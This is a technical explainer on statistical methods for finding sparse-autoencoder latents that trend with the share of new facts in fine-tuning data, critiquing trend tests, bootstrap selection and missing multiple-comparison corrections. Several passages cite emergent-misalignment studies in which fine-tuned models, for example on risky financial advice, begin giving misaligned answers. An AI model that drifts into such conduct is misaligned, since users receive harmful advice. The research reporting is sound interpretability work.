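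The fixed development questions partly protect against selecting a latent for obscurity, since they are equally obscure for every model. Such a latent would trend only if training on obscure names also changed how the model represents other names. That is possible, given the traces that Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text. Researchers could reduce the risk by matching Known and Unknown facts on the popularity of their subjects.

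Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts, although these would give more control. Facts about invented people cover only a small part of what counts as new knowledge, since a new fact usually adds a detail about a subject the model has already encountered. A false fact about a real person may overwrite something the model knows, which is a different process from learning something new. Invented facts also call for care because Kaplan and colleagues found that the damage from them depended heavily on how the names were made up.

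The loss of Known facts is also still a problem for the latents, because a latent whose activation falls along the gradient might be responding to that loss. Gekhman and colleagues' deletion test shows that Unknown facts harm accuracy, but the MoRFI paper has no equivalent test for activations. Training a second series on the Known portions alone would identify latents that respond to this loss, but would require another set of runs.

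Finally, the residual vectors could get longer as the Unknown share rises, which would tend to raise many latent activations at once. Recording the average vector length in each condition is an easy way to check this. The MoRFI results are some indirect evidence against it for Llama, where more latents passed the selection for falling (261) than for rising (160).

### Training length as the variable

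The researcher can also arrange the same 42 models in a series by training length, averaging over the seven mixtures. This requires no additional models, but longer training causes overfitting and general drift as well as teaching new facts. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the middle-layer vectors for real places moved during fine-tuning. The vectors moved about 5% within the first epoch regardless of what the names looked like, which they attribute to learning the task format. The figure then stayed at about 5% for random identifiers but rose to about 11% for name-like places. Most of the format learning should therefore be over before the first MoRFI checkpoint, but the later changes still have several causes.

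The two series select many of the same latents, and Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that both capture a shared signal. But the four Llama latents they name as examples all move in opposite directions along the two series. Latents 27191, 30382 and 2378 rise with the Unknown share and fall with training length, while latent 31426 does the reverse. In Gemma and Mistral, some of the overlapping latents keep the same direction and others switch. If longer training simply had the same effect as adding unknown facts, the directions should agree. Averaging over mixtures that include the all-Known one may explain part of the mismatch, but training length doesn't seem to measure the same thing as the Unknown share.

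### Whether the SAE still fits

If the base model's SAE fits the fine-tuned models worse as the Unknown share rises, the worsening fit can itself create trends. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives a clear example in which the variable is pruning. It removed the smallest 20, 30 and then 50% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B. The share of variance that the original SAE failed to explain rose from 1.1% to 1.5, 2.4 and 7.7%, and the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 10.2, 10.0 and 4.5. Many latents could show a falling trend in such a series just because fewer were active.

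A series of training runs can have the same effect. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained models on their own output for five generations, alongside controls that got the same amount of training on real text. In Pythia-160M, the original SAE fitted the self-trained models progressively worse than it fitted the controls, whatever the SAE's width or design. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect depended strongly on depth and was largest in the late layer. But this training was much more destructive than learning a few thousand facts. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was more than twice the control's.

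Ordinary fine-tuning seems to affect SAEs less, as suggested by the small reconstruction losses Galichin and colleagues found in chat models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared SAEs from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream 7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On the instruction-tuned model, both sets of SAEs worked almost equally well at every layer tested except the deepest. This supports Dimakopoulos and colleagues' use of middle layers, but their paper doesn't report the reconstruction error for each mixture, which would test this directly.

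Adapting the SAE to each model is not a simple remedy. Gupte and colleagues found that it largely restored reconstruction, but in Pythia the information needed for various tasks remained less concentrated in a few latents. They show with a linear model why this can happen. If $W$ holds the dictionary directions and $Q$ rotates them within the space they span, then

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

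The reconstruction is identical, although every latent has changed. With separate SAEs, there would also be no common set of latents to compare in the trend test. Training one SAE on activations from all the conditions would avoid this.

Even a well-fitting SAE can turn a single change into many trends. Suppose fine-tuning moves the residual vector along one direction $v$, by an amount $g(p)$ that grows with the share $p$. An active latent with encoder direction $w_k$ then changes by $g(p)\,\langle w_k, v\rangle$. Every such latent that overlaps with $v$ will rise or fall steadily as $p$ grows, even if its meaning is unrelated to the change.

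Individual neurons are an alternative to SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLP layers are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Neurons need no separate dictionary, so there is no reconstruction error. Fine-tuning can still change what a neuron responds to, so researchers would have to check for that.

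### How to spend seven runs

The choice of conditions depends on what the researcher wants to learn. If a latent responds to the share in a straight line, the precision of the estimated slope depends on how widely the runs spread around their average:

$$\text{Var}(\text{slope}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{7}(p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs, and a larger $S$ means a more precise slope estimate. The table compares four ways to place seven runs, with $S$ calculated from shares as fractions between 0 and 1.

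| Placement of the runs | Distinct settings | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0%, four at 100% | 2 | 1.714 |
| Two at 0%, two at 100%, one each at 25, 50 and 75% | 5 | 1.125 |
| MoRFI: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 100% | 7 | 0.945 |
| Seven evenly spaced shares | 7 | 0.778 |

Putting all the runs at the two ends measures the slope more precisely than the MoRFI spacing does (its $S$ is about 1.8 times as large), but it doesn't show the shape of the trend between them. The MoRFI spacing measures the slope more precisely than even spacing does, and its runs at 10% and 90% can also reveal latents that react to the first small dose or only to the last one. For example, Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent reacted early, having already risen substantially at 5% bad data.

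The design with two runs at each end is a reasonable compromise. It gives about 19% more information about the slope than the MoRFI spacing and keeps three intermediate points, but having fewer distinct settings makes it harder for a latent to pass a trend test. The repeated runs would also show how much a latent's mean varies between models trained on the same mixture.

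## Testing each feature for a trend

The trend test uses only one number per latent for each condition, no matter how a researcher spaces the runs. Dimakopoulos and colleagues get these numbers by averaging, apply two standard tests of order to them, and keep the latents that pass both at the 5% level.

### From an array to seven means

Take the share of Unknown facts as the variable. The mean activation of latent $k$ for mixture $p$ is then an average over all $N = 10{,}461$ development questions $i$, as before, and also over all $T = 6$ training lengths $t$:

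$$m_k(p) = \frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{k,i}(p,t)$$

Each latent has seven means, one per mixture, or six when training length is the variable. Dimakopoulos and colleagues repeat the calculation on 1,000 resampled sets of questions and apply the same tests each time.

Averaging over six models reduces the noise in each mean, by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$ (about 2.4) if the noise is independent across runs and about equally large in each. But the average can hide how the Unknown share and training length interact. A latent that rises with the Unknown share after 50 epochs and falls with it after 10 may have a flat average. A latent that is flat at five training lengths and rises strongly at the sixth still passes, because its average rises steadily. The early-stopped models probably add little to any trend, because Gekhman and colleagues found that such models had learned few of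 their Unknown facts. Testing each training length separately would show which of the selected latents trend at all of them.

### The two tests

Write the means of one latent as $m_1, \dots, m_n$, in the order of the conditions. The Spearman test replaces each mean with its rank $r_i$, from 1 for the smallest to $n$ for the largest, and compares the ranks with the positions. If no two means are equal, the correlation is

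$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad d_i = r_i - i$$

With seven conditions, this simplifies to $\rho = 1 - \sum d_i^2/56$. A feature that rises from each condition to the next has $\rho = 1$, and one that falls each time has $\rho = -1$.

The Mann–Kendall test looks at every pair of conditions. It adds 1 for each pair in which the later mean is higher and subtracts 1 for each pair in which it is lower:

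$$S = \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}(m_j - m_i)$$

Seven conditions ($n = 7$) form 21 pairs, so $S$ runs from $-21$ to $21$. If all orders are equally likely, $S$ has mean zero and variance $n(n-1)(2n+5)/18$. The usual test moves $S$ one unit towards zero, divides the result by the standard deviation of $S$, and compares it with a standard normal distribution.

A latent counts as increasing if both tests give $p < 0.05$ and both statistics are positive, and as decreasing if both are significant and negative. The tests use only the order of the means, so a latent that rises in six steps from 0.1000 to 0.1006 scores the same as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The size of the change matters only in the ranking afterwards, from which Dimakopoulos and colleagues keep at most 1,000 latents in each direction.

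### Three invented latents

The latents in this table are invented. Their means are in order from 0 to 100% Unknown.

| Latent | Seven means | Last minus first | $S$ | $\rho$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.20 | 21 | 1.00 | kept |
| B | 0.40, 1.10, 0.30, 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 1.00 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.07 | rejected |
| C | 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.60, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.49 | 13 | 0.79 | rejected |

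Latent A rises at every step, so all 21 pairs are in rising order. Latent B changes three times as much between the two ends of the gradient, but only 11 of its 21 pairs are in rising order, about as many as in a shuffled list.

Latent C is harder to dismiss because its activation jumps from about 0.11 in the first three conditions to about 0.60 in the last four, with very little variation within each group. But four of its pairs are out of order: 0.12 comes before 0.11, 0.60 comes before both 0.58 and 0.59, and 0.61 comes before 0.59. The other 17 pairs are in order, so $S = 17 - 4 = 13$ and the Mann–Kendall $p$-value is 0.07. C fails the test because of differences of one or two hundredths.

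### How much disorder the tests allow

With seven conditions, the variance of $S$ is $7 \times 6 \times 19/18 = 44.3$, and its standard deviation is 6.66. A rising trend is significant at the 5% level if $S - 1$ exceeds $1.96 \times 6.66 = 13.05$. Without ties, the 21 pairs always give an odd $S$, so the lowest significant value is 15. Each misordered pair lowers $S$ by 2 from its maximum of 21, so a rising latent can have up to three misordered pairs and still pass.

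Counting the orders directly gives the same limit. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven means, 76 have at most three pairs out of rising order, and another 76 have at most three pairs out of falling order. Together these are 3.0% of all orders. Allowing a fourth misordered pair would raise this to 6.9%, above the 5% threshold. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of conditions.

| Conditions | Pairs | Lowest passing $S$ | Misordered pairs allowed | Random orders that pass |
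|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | none | none can pass | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 13 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 15 | 3 | 3.0% |
| 8 | 28 | 18 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 45 | 23 | 11 | 4.7% |

With four conditions, even a perfect trend is not significant, because four means fall into rising or falling order by chance in 2 of 24 cases, or 8.3%. With five, only a perfect order is significant, so a single reversal between two nearly equal neighbours eliminates the latent. The test for training length has six conditions and allows one misordered pair, which makes it stricter than the test for the Unknown share, which has seven conditions and allows three.

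Researchers who repeat some of their runs should avoid averaging the repeats before the test. In the design with two runs at each end and one at each of the three conditions in between, averaging leaves five means, and a latent passes only if all five are in order. Jonckheere's trend test keeps all seven models separate and counts only pairs from different conditions. There are 19 such pairs, and a latent can pass with two of them out of order.

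All these thresholds assume that every order is equally likely when the variable has no effect. Successive checkpoints of a single training run break this assumption, because each one starts from where the last one ended. If a latent's mean drifts at random, with each step equally likely to go up or down, it will rise at every step or fall at every step across seven checkpoints once in 32 times, compared with once in 2,520 for seven independent means. Dimakopoulos and colleagues trained separate models for the different lengths, which avoids the problem if the runs are independent. But they used a constant learning rate, so runs that also shared a random seed would largely repeat the same early epochs. The mixtures could have a milder form of the problem if neighbouring ones share many of the same facts.

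### Whether two tests are better than one

Dimakopoulos and colleagues use both tests because an isolated out-of-order point at either end of the series can occasionally skew the Spearman result. The Spearman test squares each displacement, which gives a badly misplaced point a lot of weight. With seven conditions, however, a latent with only one misplaced point passes either both tests or neither. Suppose the means rise steadily except for one that is $k$ places from where it belongs. It creates $k$ misordered pairs and makes $\sum d_i^2$ equal to $k^2 + k$. The Mann–Kendall test allows $k$ up to 3. The Spearman test has the same limit, because it needs $\rho$ of at least 0.786, which means that $\sum d_i^2$ can be at most 12.

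The tests disagree only when several means are slightly out of place. Of the 5,040 orders, 242 pass the Spearman test, and 152 of those also pass the Mann–Kendall test. Latent C's order, with $\rho = 0.786$, is one of the 90 that pass only the Spearman test. No order passes only the Mann–Kendall test, so without ties, that test alone would select the same latents as both tests together. The same is true with six conditions, because the one misordered pair that Mann–Kendall allows still leaves $\rho$ at 0.943, which passes the Spearman test.

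The extra test does no harm, but passing both is no stronger evidence than passing Mann–Kendall alone. A latent that either test wrongly rejects is still excluded, because it has to pass both.

### Latents that jump

Latent C belongs to a larger class. Suppose a latent jumps between the third and fourth conditions, and its means on each side of the jump vary only through noise. Every pair that spans the jump is then in order, so only pairs on the same side can be out of order. The three low means have six possible orders, of which 1, 2, 2 and 1 have 0, 1, 2 and 3 misordered pairs. The four high means have 24 possible orders, of which 1, 3, 5 and 6 have 0, 1, 2 and 3. Combining the two sides gives

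$$1 + 5 + 13 + 23 = 42$$

orders with at most three misordered pairs in total, out of $6 \times 24 = 144$. The latent therefore passes 29% of the time, however large the jump is. Jumps nearer the ends do worse.

| Position of the jump | Orders that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After the first condition, or before the last | 49 of 720 | 7% |
| After the second, or before the last two | 43 of 240 | 18% |
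| After the third, or before the last three | 42 of 144 | 29% |

The top row includes a latent that responds fully to the first 10% of Unknown facts and then stays level. Such a latent could be important because it would distinguish training with no new facts from training with some, but the test would discard it about 14 times in 15.

Removing the noise doesn't solve the problem. If the three low means are exactly equal and the four high means are too, the ties add nothing to $S$, which reaches only 12. With the standard correction for ties, the $p$-value is 0.052, so the latent narrowly fails. Exact ties are rare in averages over thousands of questions, except when a latent never activates and its mean is zero. A latent that is inactive in the first five conditions, first activates at 90% and has a higher mean at 100% also narrowly fails, with a $p$-value of 0.057. If it first activates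 at 75% and its mean then keeps rising, it passes.

The 29% figure applies when the latent's true level is flat before and after the jump. A latent that jumps and then keeps rising will pass much more often, because its later means tend to be in order. The pass rate also rises with the number of conditions. For a jump in the middle, it is 14% (5 in 36) with six conditions, as in the test for training length, and 69% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the series gets longer.

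### Latents that rise and fall back

A latent that peaks in the middle of the series fails for a different reason. Pairs on the way up add to $S$, while pairs on the way down subtract from it. For a symmetrical hump, these contributions cancel, and adding conditions doesn't help. U-shaped responses fail in the same way.

A latent that rises through the first six conditions and drops at the seventh still passes if its last mean is above at least three of the others. The final list can therefore include a few latents that had started to fall by 100%. If the last mean is below the first, the latent fails, even if it rose steadily from 0 to 90%.

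### Whether real features behave this way

The misses matter only if important latents jump or reverse in practice. The clearest examples of temporary features come from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studied three checkpoints of Pythia 1B, a small open model, after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several models at once. Each feature therefore keeps the same identity across checkpoints, although its direction can differ between them.

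They measured how much each feature helps the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The effect of a feature at checkpoint $c$, written $\text{IE}_c$, is how far the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature's activation were set to zero. (They estimated it from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn.) They then divided the size of each effect by the total for the three checkpoints:

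$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2| + |\text{IE}_3|}$$

Feature 11274, which responds to compound nouns in scientific writing, scored 0.00, 1.00 and 0.00. It mattered only at the 4-billion-token checkpoint. Feature 3852, which detects the string "man", had U-shaped scores of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Feature 7489, which detects the noun "woman", scored 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. A search for steady trends in these scores would miss all three features.

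But these are shares of a causal effect, and a feature's effect can change while its average activation stays the same. A crosscoder also computes only one activation per feature from all the checkpoints together, so there is no mean activation for each checkpoint to test. Bayazit and colleagues report that features shared by only the first and last checkpoints were relatively sparse and generally harder to interpret, often activating on random tokens or punctuation. The most important features tended to matter at both 4 and 286 billion tokens. So temporary and U-shaped features exist, but U-shaped ones seem to be a minority.

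Gradual change appears to be more common. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of SAEs on successive checkpoints of Pythia 410M, initializing each SAE from the previous one so that each feature kept its number. For each feature, they took the 25 texts that activated it most at the end of training and measured how similar the model's activations on those texts were at earlier checkpoints, compared with activations on random texts. For most features, the similarity rose smoothly. Features for broad concepts typically started low, rose and levelled off, while features for single tokens were often well formed from the start.

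This is moderately encouraging for trend selection, but it provides little evidence about temporary features. Xu and colleagues chose the texts by what activated each feature at the final checkpoint, so the measure would mostly miss a feature that had appeared and disappeared by then. The levelling-off is also a problem for a coarse gradient, because a smooth rise looks like a jump if only one or two of seven conditions fall on the slope.

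The study also found features whose meaning shifted during training, from one token to another or from a token to a broader concept. A trend in such a latent's activation would combine two different meanings. Such shifts are less likely in fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining, but they are a reason to look at a selected latent's strongest examples at both ends of the series.

Pretraining also provides an example of a jump along a series of data mixtures. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts at shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then about 80% at 0.4. Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 0.2, the 410M model still recalled almost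 nothing after seeing each biography about 200 times, and a 70M model did no better after about 3,000.

Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to limited capacity. A model lowers its overall loss most by using its capacity where each unit reduces loss the most. Below a certain share, the biographies appear too rarely to be worth storing, but they quickly become worthwhile above it. The same effect is unlikely in the MoRFI experiment, where the models eventually learned their whole training sets. Gu and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than latents, and the two can behave differently. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent, for example, rose well before any misaligned answers appeared. A threshold in behaviour therefore doesn't show that the underlying latents jump, though it is a good reason to check.

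Evidence from fine-tuning is less consistent. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for a sudden transition that earlier work had reported in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. One version of the experiment trained only a single small adapter, a set of added weights. To find turning points, they compared the adapter's vector $v_t$ at step $t$ with its values five steps before and after:

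$$\cos(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t)$$

The result is $-1$ if the vector moves in a straight line and $+1$ if it reverses direction. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases. Rao and colleagues conclude that such signs do not consistently track misaligned behaviour.

They also found that one abrupt change was mostly an artefact of answer length. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again. A latent that jumps along a gradient could likewise be responding to an unintended difference in length or format.

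*Emergent Misalignment* measured the behaviour of Qwen2.5 7B at every checkpoint while fine-tuning it on medical and mathematical data. Misalignment developed gradually overall, but in the medical models hallucination spiked early, about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious traits emerged. A latent that followed the hallucination score and then levelled off would rise mostly in the first few conditions and could easily fail a trend test. A latent for malicious traits would rise mostly near the end.

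These studies suggest that gradual change is common enough for trend selection to find useful latents, but not that this method finds nearly all of them. None counts how many latents change abruptly or reverse direction along a fine-tuning gradient, although the MoRFI activations would allow such a count.

### Catching what the trend test misses

The simplest remedy is to relax the threshold to allow a fourth misordered pair. Latent C would then pass, and the pass rate for a jump after the third condition would rise from 29% to 50%. However, the share of random orders that pass would more than double, so many more of the dictionary's 32,768 latents could pass by chance.

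A test designed for jumps is a better choice, but it can't rely only on the order of the means. Suppose a researcher correctly predicts that the jump will fall between the third and fourth conditions. The first three conditions will have the three lowest or three highest means by chance in 2 of 35 cases, or 5.7%. Even a perfect jump would not be significant unless the researcher had also predicted its direction, which lowers the probability to 2.9%. Searching for the best place to split the series makes chance matches even more likely.

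The test therefore has to use the size of the jump. One way is to divide the difference between the two groups of means by its standard error, as in a $t$-test. With the split after the third condition, this gives about 54 for latent C, 3.9 for latent A and 0.3 for latent B. However, the standard error comes from only seven means, and in a large dictionary some latents will have unusually small variation by chance. Repeated runs at one or two conditions would give a better estimate of the noise.

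Humps and U-shapes need a separate rule. A strict one would keep any latent whose means change direction exactly once, either rising then falling or falling then rising. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 124 (2.5%) fit this rule, so it admits slightly fewer random orders than the trend test does. It requires a perfect order, so it will miss noisy examples. The researcher should report hump and U-shaped latents separately, because a temporary response supports a different explanation from a steady one.

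When a jump looks real, training another model at an intermediate level is often more informative than running another statistical test. For latent C, a model trained at 35% Unknown would show whether the activation is already high, still low or in between. An intermediate value would suggest a steep but continuous rise.

The easiest safeguard is to publish a list of the latents that failed the trend test despite a large difference between the two ends, with all seven means for each. Readers could then tell an erratic latent like B from a jump like C, and researchers could steer the most promising ones. Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered some of their rejected latents with large differences, and most did not improve accuracy. A list chosen by the difference between the ends will still miss symmetrical humps, but researchers can catch those by ranking latents by the difference between their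 highest and lowest means.

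## What the bootstrap rules out and what it does not

Dimakopoulos and colleagues repeat their trend tests on 1,000 random samples of the development questions and keep only the latents that every sample selects. This protects well against trends that depend on a few questions, but not against trends that arose by accident during training, because all 1,000 repetitions use the same models.

### A thousand repetitions

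The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary with different data. It draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and repeats the analysis on each. In MoRFI, each repetition (a replicate) draws 10,461 questions from a development set of the same size, so some questions appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The trend tests use each latent's average over the drawn questions.

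Each bootstrap draw uses the same questions for all seven models, so a question that activates the latent strongly in every model raises all seven means and hardly affects their order.

In each replicate, the algorithm applies the two trend tests and, from the latents that pass, lists the 1,000 with the largest total rises and the 1,000 with the largest total falls. If a latent appears on a list in $C$ of the $R = 1{,}000$ replicates, its *selection frequency* for that direction is $C/R$. The first version of the MoRFI paper ranked latents by this frequency and set no cut-off. The current version keeps the latents with $C/R = 1$.

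The published pseudocode gives failing latents a value of minus infinity and then takes the 1,000 largest rises. If fewer than 1,000 latents pass, a reimplementation that follows the pseudocode would fill the remaining places with failing ones, possibly the same ones every time. Dimakopoulos and colleagues probably drop failing latents in their own code, since they report that every selected latent changes in the expected direction between the two end models.

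### What a frequency of 1 rules out

If a latent activates on only five of the 10,461 questions, about seven in 1,000 replicates will contain none of those five. The latent will not activate in those replicates, so it will almost certainly be excluded from the final set.

A latent that activates on many questions can also have an unstable order if two of its means are nearly equal. Let $d$ be the difference between two neighbouring means and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference across questions. The standard error is $s/\sqrt{10{,}461}$, or about $s/102$. If $d$ is 3.5 standard errors, a replicate reverses the two means about once in 4,300 times, and there is a 79% chance that none of the 1,000 replicates does. Since 3.5 standard errors is 3.4% of $s$, even a small difference between two models can give a stable order with this many questions.

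The cut-off is strict. A latent that passes in 99.9% of possible bootstrap samples has only a 37% chance of passing in all 1,000 replicates, and doubling the number of replicates would reduce that to 14%. Some latents with good evidence for a trend will therefore miss the final set by chance.

The bootstrap also treats the questions as independent draws from one population. Questions about music labels make up 9% of the training pool. If their share of the development set is similar, every replicate contains more than 800 of them, and a latent that trends only on these questions can still reach a frequency of 1. Leaving out one relation at a time would show which trends depend on a single kind of question.

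### Stability selection

The procedure closely resembles a general method that *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) introduced for choosing relevant variables from a large set. The method draws random halves of the data, runs any selection method on each half, and keeps the variables selected in a large enough share of the halves. In one test, Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled the measurements of all but six of 4,088 bacterial genes, so that only those six could be related to the outcome. A standard method, tuned in the usual way, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Selection frequency clearly separated at least four of the six unshuffled genes from the shuffled ones, and it separated all six when they added some randomness to the selection method itself.

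Stability selection comes with a limit on errors. Let $p$ be the number of variables, $q$ the average number selected from one half, and $\pi$ the share of halves that must select a variable. The expected number $V$ of noise variables in the final set then satisfies

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

Under the assumptions below, the procedure selects a given noise variable on one half of the data with probability at most $q/p$. The two halves share no data, so it selects the variable on both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. If it selects a variable on a share $\pi$ of all halves, it must select that variable on both halves in at least a share $2\pi - 1$ of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a given noise variable reaches this share is at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$, and multiplying by the number of variables, $p$, gives the bound.

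MoRFI lists at most 1,000 latents per direction and requires $\pi = 1$. With these values, the bound would be $1{,}000^2/32{,}768$, or about 31 false selections per direction, for Llama and Gemma, and about 15 for Mistral, which has a larger dictionary. MoRFI uses bootstrap samples instead of halves of the data, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann expect the two to behave similarly. An earlier method, Bolasso, also used the bootstrap with a cut-off of 1. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) explains that Bolasso's final set is the intersection of all the selected sets.

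The bound assumes that the data points are independent, that the selection does no worse than random guessing, and that the noise variables are exchangeable, which makes them all equally likely to be selected. The last assumption is doubtful for SAE latents, because some activate on almost every question and others on very few. Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the last two assumptions because it bounds the number of selected variables with a low selection probability, whether or not they are noise.

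For MoRFI, both versions cover only the noise from the choice of questions. The two halves of the development set contain different questions but go through the same models, so if a latent's seven means are in rising order by accident, they will usually be in rising order in both halves. The probability of a false selection is then about 1.5%, the chance that a random order passes as rising, and not 1.5% squared. For Llama's dictionary, a rate of 1.5% would select 494 latents by chance, while the squared rate would select 7.

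### Accidents of training

The mean of latent $k$ in replicate $r$, written $m^*_{k,r}(p)$ for mixture $p$, has three parts:

$$m^*_{k,r}(p) = f_k(p) + e_k(p) + \delta_{k,r}(p)$$

Here $f_k(p)$ is the latent's true response to the mixture, defined as its average over many training runs. The deviation of the particular models trained on that mixture is $e_k(p)$, and $\delta_{k,r}(p)$ comes from the sample of questions. Only $\delta$ changes between replicates. If $f_k$ is flat and the seven values of $e_k$ happen to rise, the latent can reach a frequency of 1 even though the mixture has no effect on it. Adding questions shrinks $\delta$, which makes the accidental order more stable.

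Averaging over six training lengths makes $e$ smaller, which helps the tests detect latents that do respond. It doesn't reduce the false selections, because the tests use only the order of the means, and small random differences fall into rising order as often as large ones.

Sources of such noise in fine-tuning include the order of the examples, the facts drawn for each mixture, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dimakopoulos and colleagues used attention dropout for Llama and Mistral but not for Gemma. The MoRFI paper reports no repeated runs with new random seeds, so the size of $e$ is unknown.

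In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem as the difference between one trained model, which they call an artifact, and the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds so that other researchers could draw conclusions about the procedure. In their terms, a selection frequency of 1 describes the 42 artifacts that Dimakopoulos and colleagues trained for each base model.

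### How many latents chance could supply

If a latent's means are in random order, it has a 76 in 5,040 chance of passing the tests as rising and the same chance of passing as falling. The table compares the sizes of the final sets with the number of latents expected to pass if every latent's means were in random order.

| Final set | Latents kept | Expected from random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, rising | 160 | 494 |
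| Llama, falling | 261 | 494 |
| Gemma, rising | 713 | 494 |
| Gemma, falling | 463 | 494 |
| Mistral, rising | 642 | 988 |
| Mistral, falling | 611 | 988 |

Only one of the six sets is larger than the chance figure, so their size alone is not evidence that the share of Unknown facts affected these latents. But the table doesn't show that the latents were selected by chance, and dividing the columns doesn't give a false-discovery rate (the expected share of false findings among the selected latents). Many latents never activate on the development questions, so their means are all zero and they can't pass. The chance figure should exclude them. If only a third of Llama's latents were active, for example, the chance figure would fall to 165. The requirement of $C/R = 1$ removes more latents, including some whose order arose by chance. The drop in accuracy also shows that the share of Unknown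 facts affects the model, so some latents probably respond to it.

The number of accidental passes could also vary widely from one experiment to another. If training noise moves the residual vectors mainly along one direction, every active latent that overlaps with that direction will have its means in the same order or the reverse order. In the extreme case, nearly all of these latents pass in 3% of experiments and none pass in the other 97%, although the average number of passes is the same as for independent latents.

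### The missing correction

Testing thousands of latents at the 5% level is a *multiple comparisons* problem, because some will pass by chance even if none responds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The paper reproduces the effect with a BERT model with random weights. Without a correction, some components of its activations correlate significantly with whether a film review is positive.

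The usual corrections for multiple testing are hard to apply to a gradient of seven conditions. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0000015 for 32,768 latents. The smallest $p$-value that seven means can produce is $2/5{,}040$, or 0.0004, so no latent could pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits only the false-discovery rate, is more lenient. By chance, about 13 of Llama's latents would have all seven means in perfect order, rising or falling. For 13 to be at most 5% of the selected latents, at least 261 would have to be in perfect order. About 988 latents would pass MoRFI's looser threshold by chance, so about 19,800, or 60% of the dictionary, would have to pass it.

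Dimakopoulos and colleagues respond in a footnote that the two joint tests, the requirement that $C/R = 1$, and the later steering substitute for a correction. The first two are weak substitutes because, with seven distinct means, the second test rejects nothing that the Mann–Kendall test accepts, and $C/R = 1$ deals only with noise from the questions.

Steering is a much better argument because it measures something other than the trend. If adding or subtracting a latent's direction raises accuracy on new questions, the latent is useful even if its trend was an accident. But steering doesn't show that the share of Unknown facts changed the latent. The argument is therefore reasonable for the few latents that Dimakopoulos and colleagues present as effective, but it doesn't justify describing all the selected latents as responding to new knowledge.

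### Lessons from gene expression

Biologists have faced almost the same problem for two decades. In a dose–response study, they give animals increasing doses of a drug and measure thousands of genes to find those whose activity rises or falls with the dose. The genes correspond to latents, the doses to mixtures, and the animals to trained models. Measuring the same animal again is like asking the same model more questions.

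Pramana, Lin and colleagues (2010), in *IsoGene*, analysed a study with 11,562 genes and six doses, in which four or five rats received each dose. They compared five trend tests, which all begin by fitting a curve that can only rise (or only fall) with the dose. If the means of neighbouring doses are out of order, the fit replaces them with their average. The likelihood ratio test then measures how much of the variation the curve explains:

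$$\bar{E}^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij}(y_{ij}-\hat\mu^*_i)^2}{\sum_{ij}(y_{ij}-\hat\mu)^2}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the activity of the gene in rat $j$ at dose $i$, $\hat\mu^*_i$ is the fitted value for that dose, and $\hat\mu$ is the overall mean. The other four tests divide the change from the lowest dose to the highest by an estimate of the noise. Pramana and colleagues obtained $p$-values by shuffling the dose labels among the rats 1,000 times and recalculating each statistic. They then held the false-discovery rate at 5%, once with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and once with Significance Analysis of Microarrays (SAM). SAM estimates the number of false findings from the shuffled data and usually adds a constant to the noise estimate, so that genes with unusually little variation don't dominate the list.

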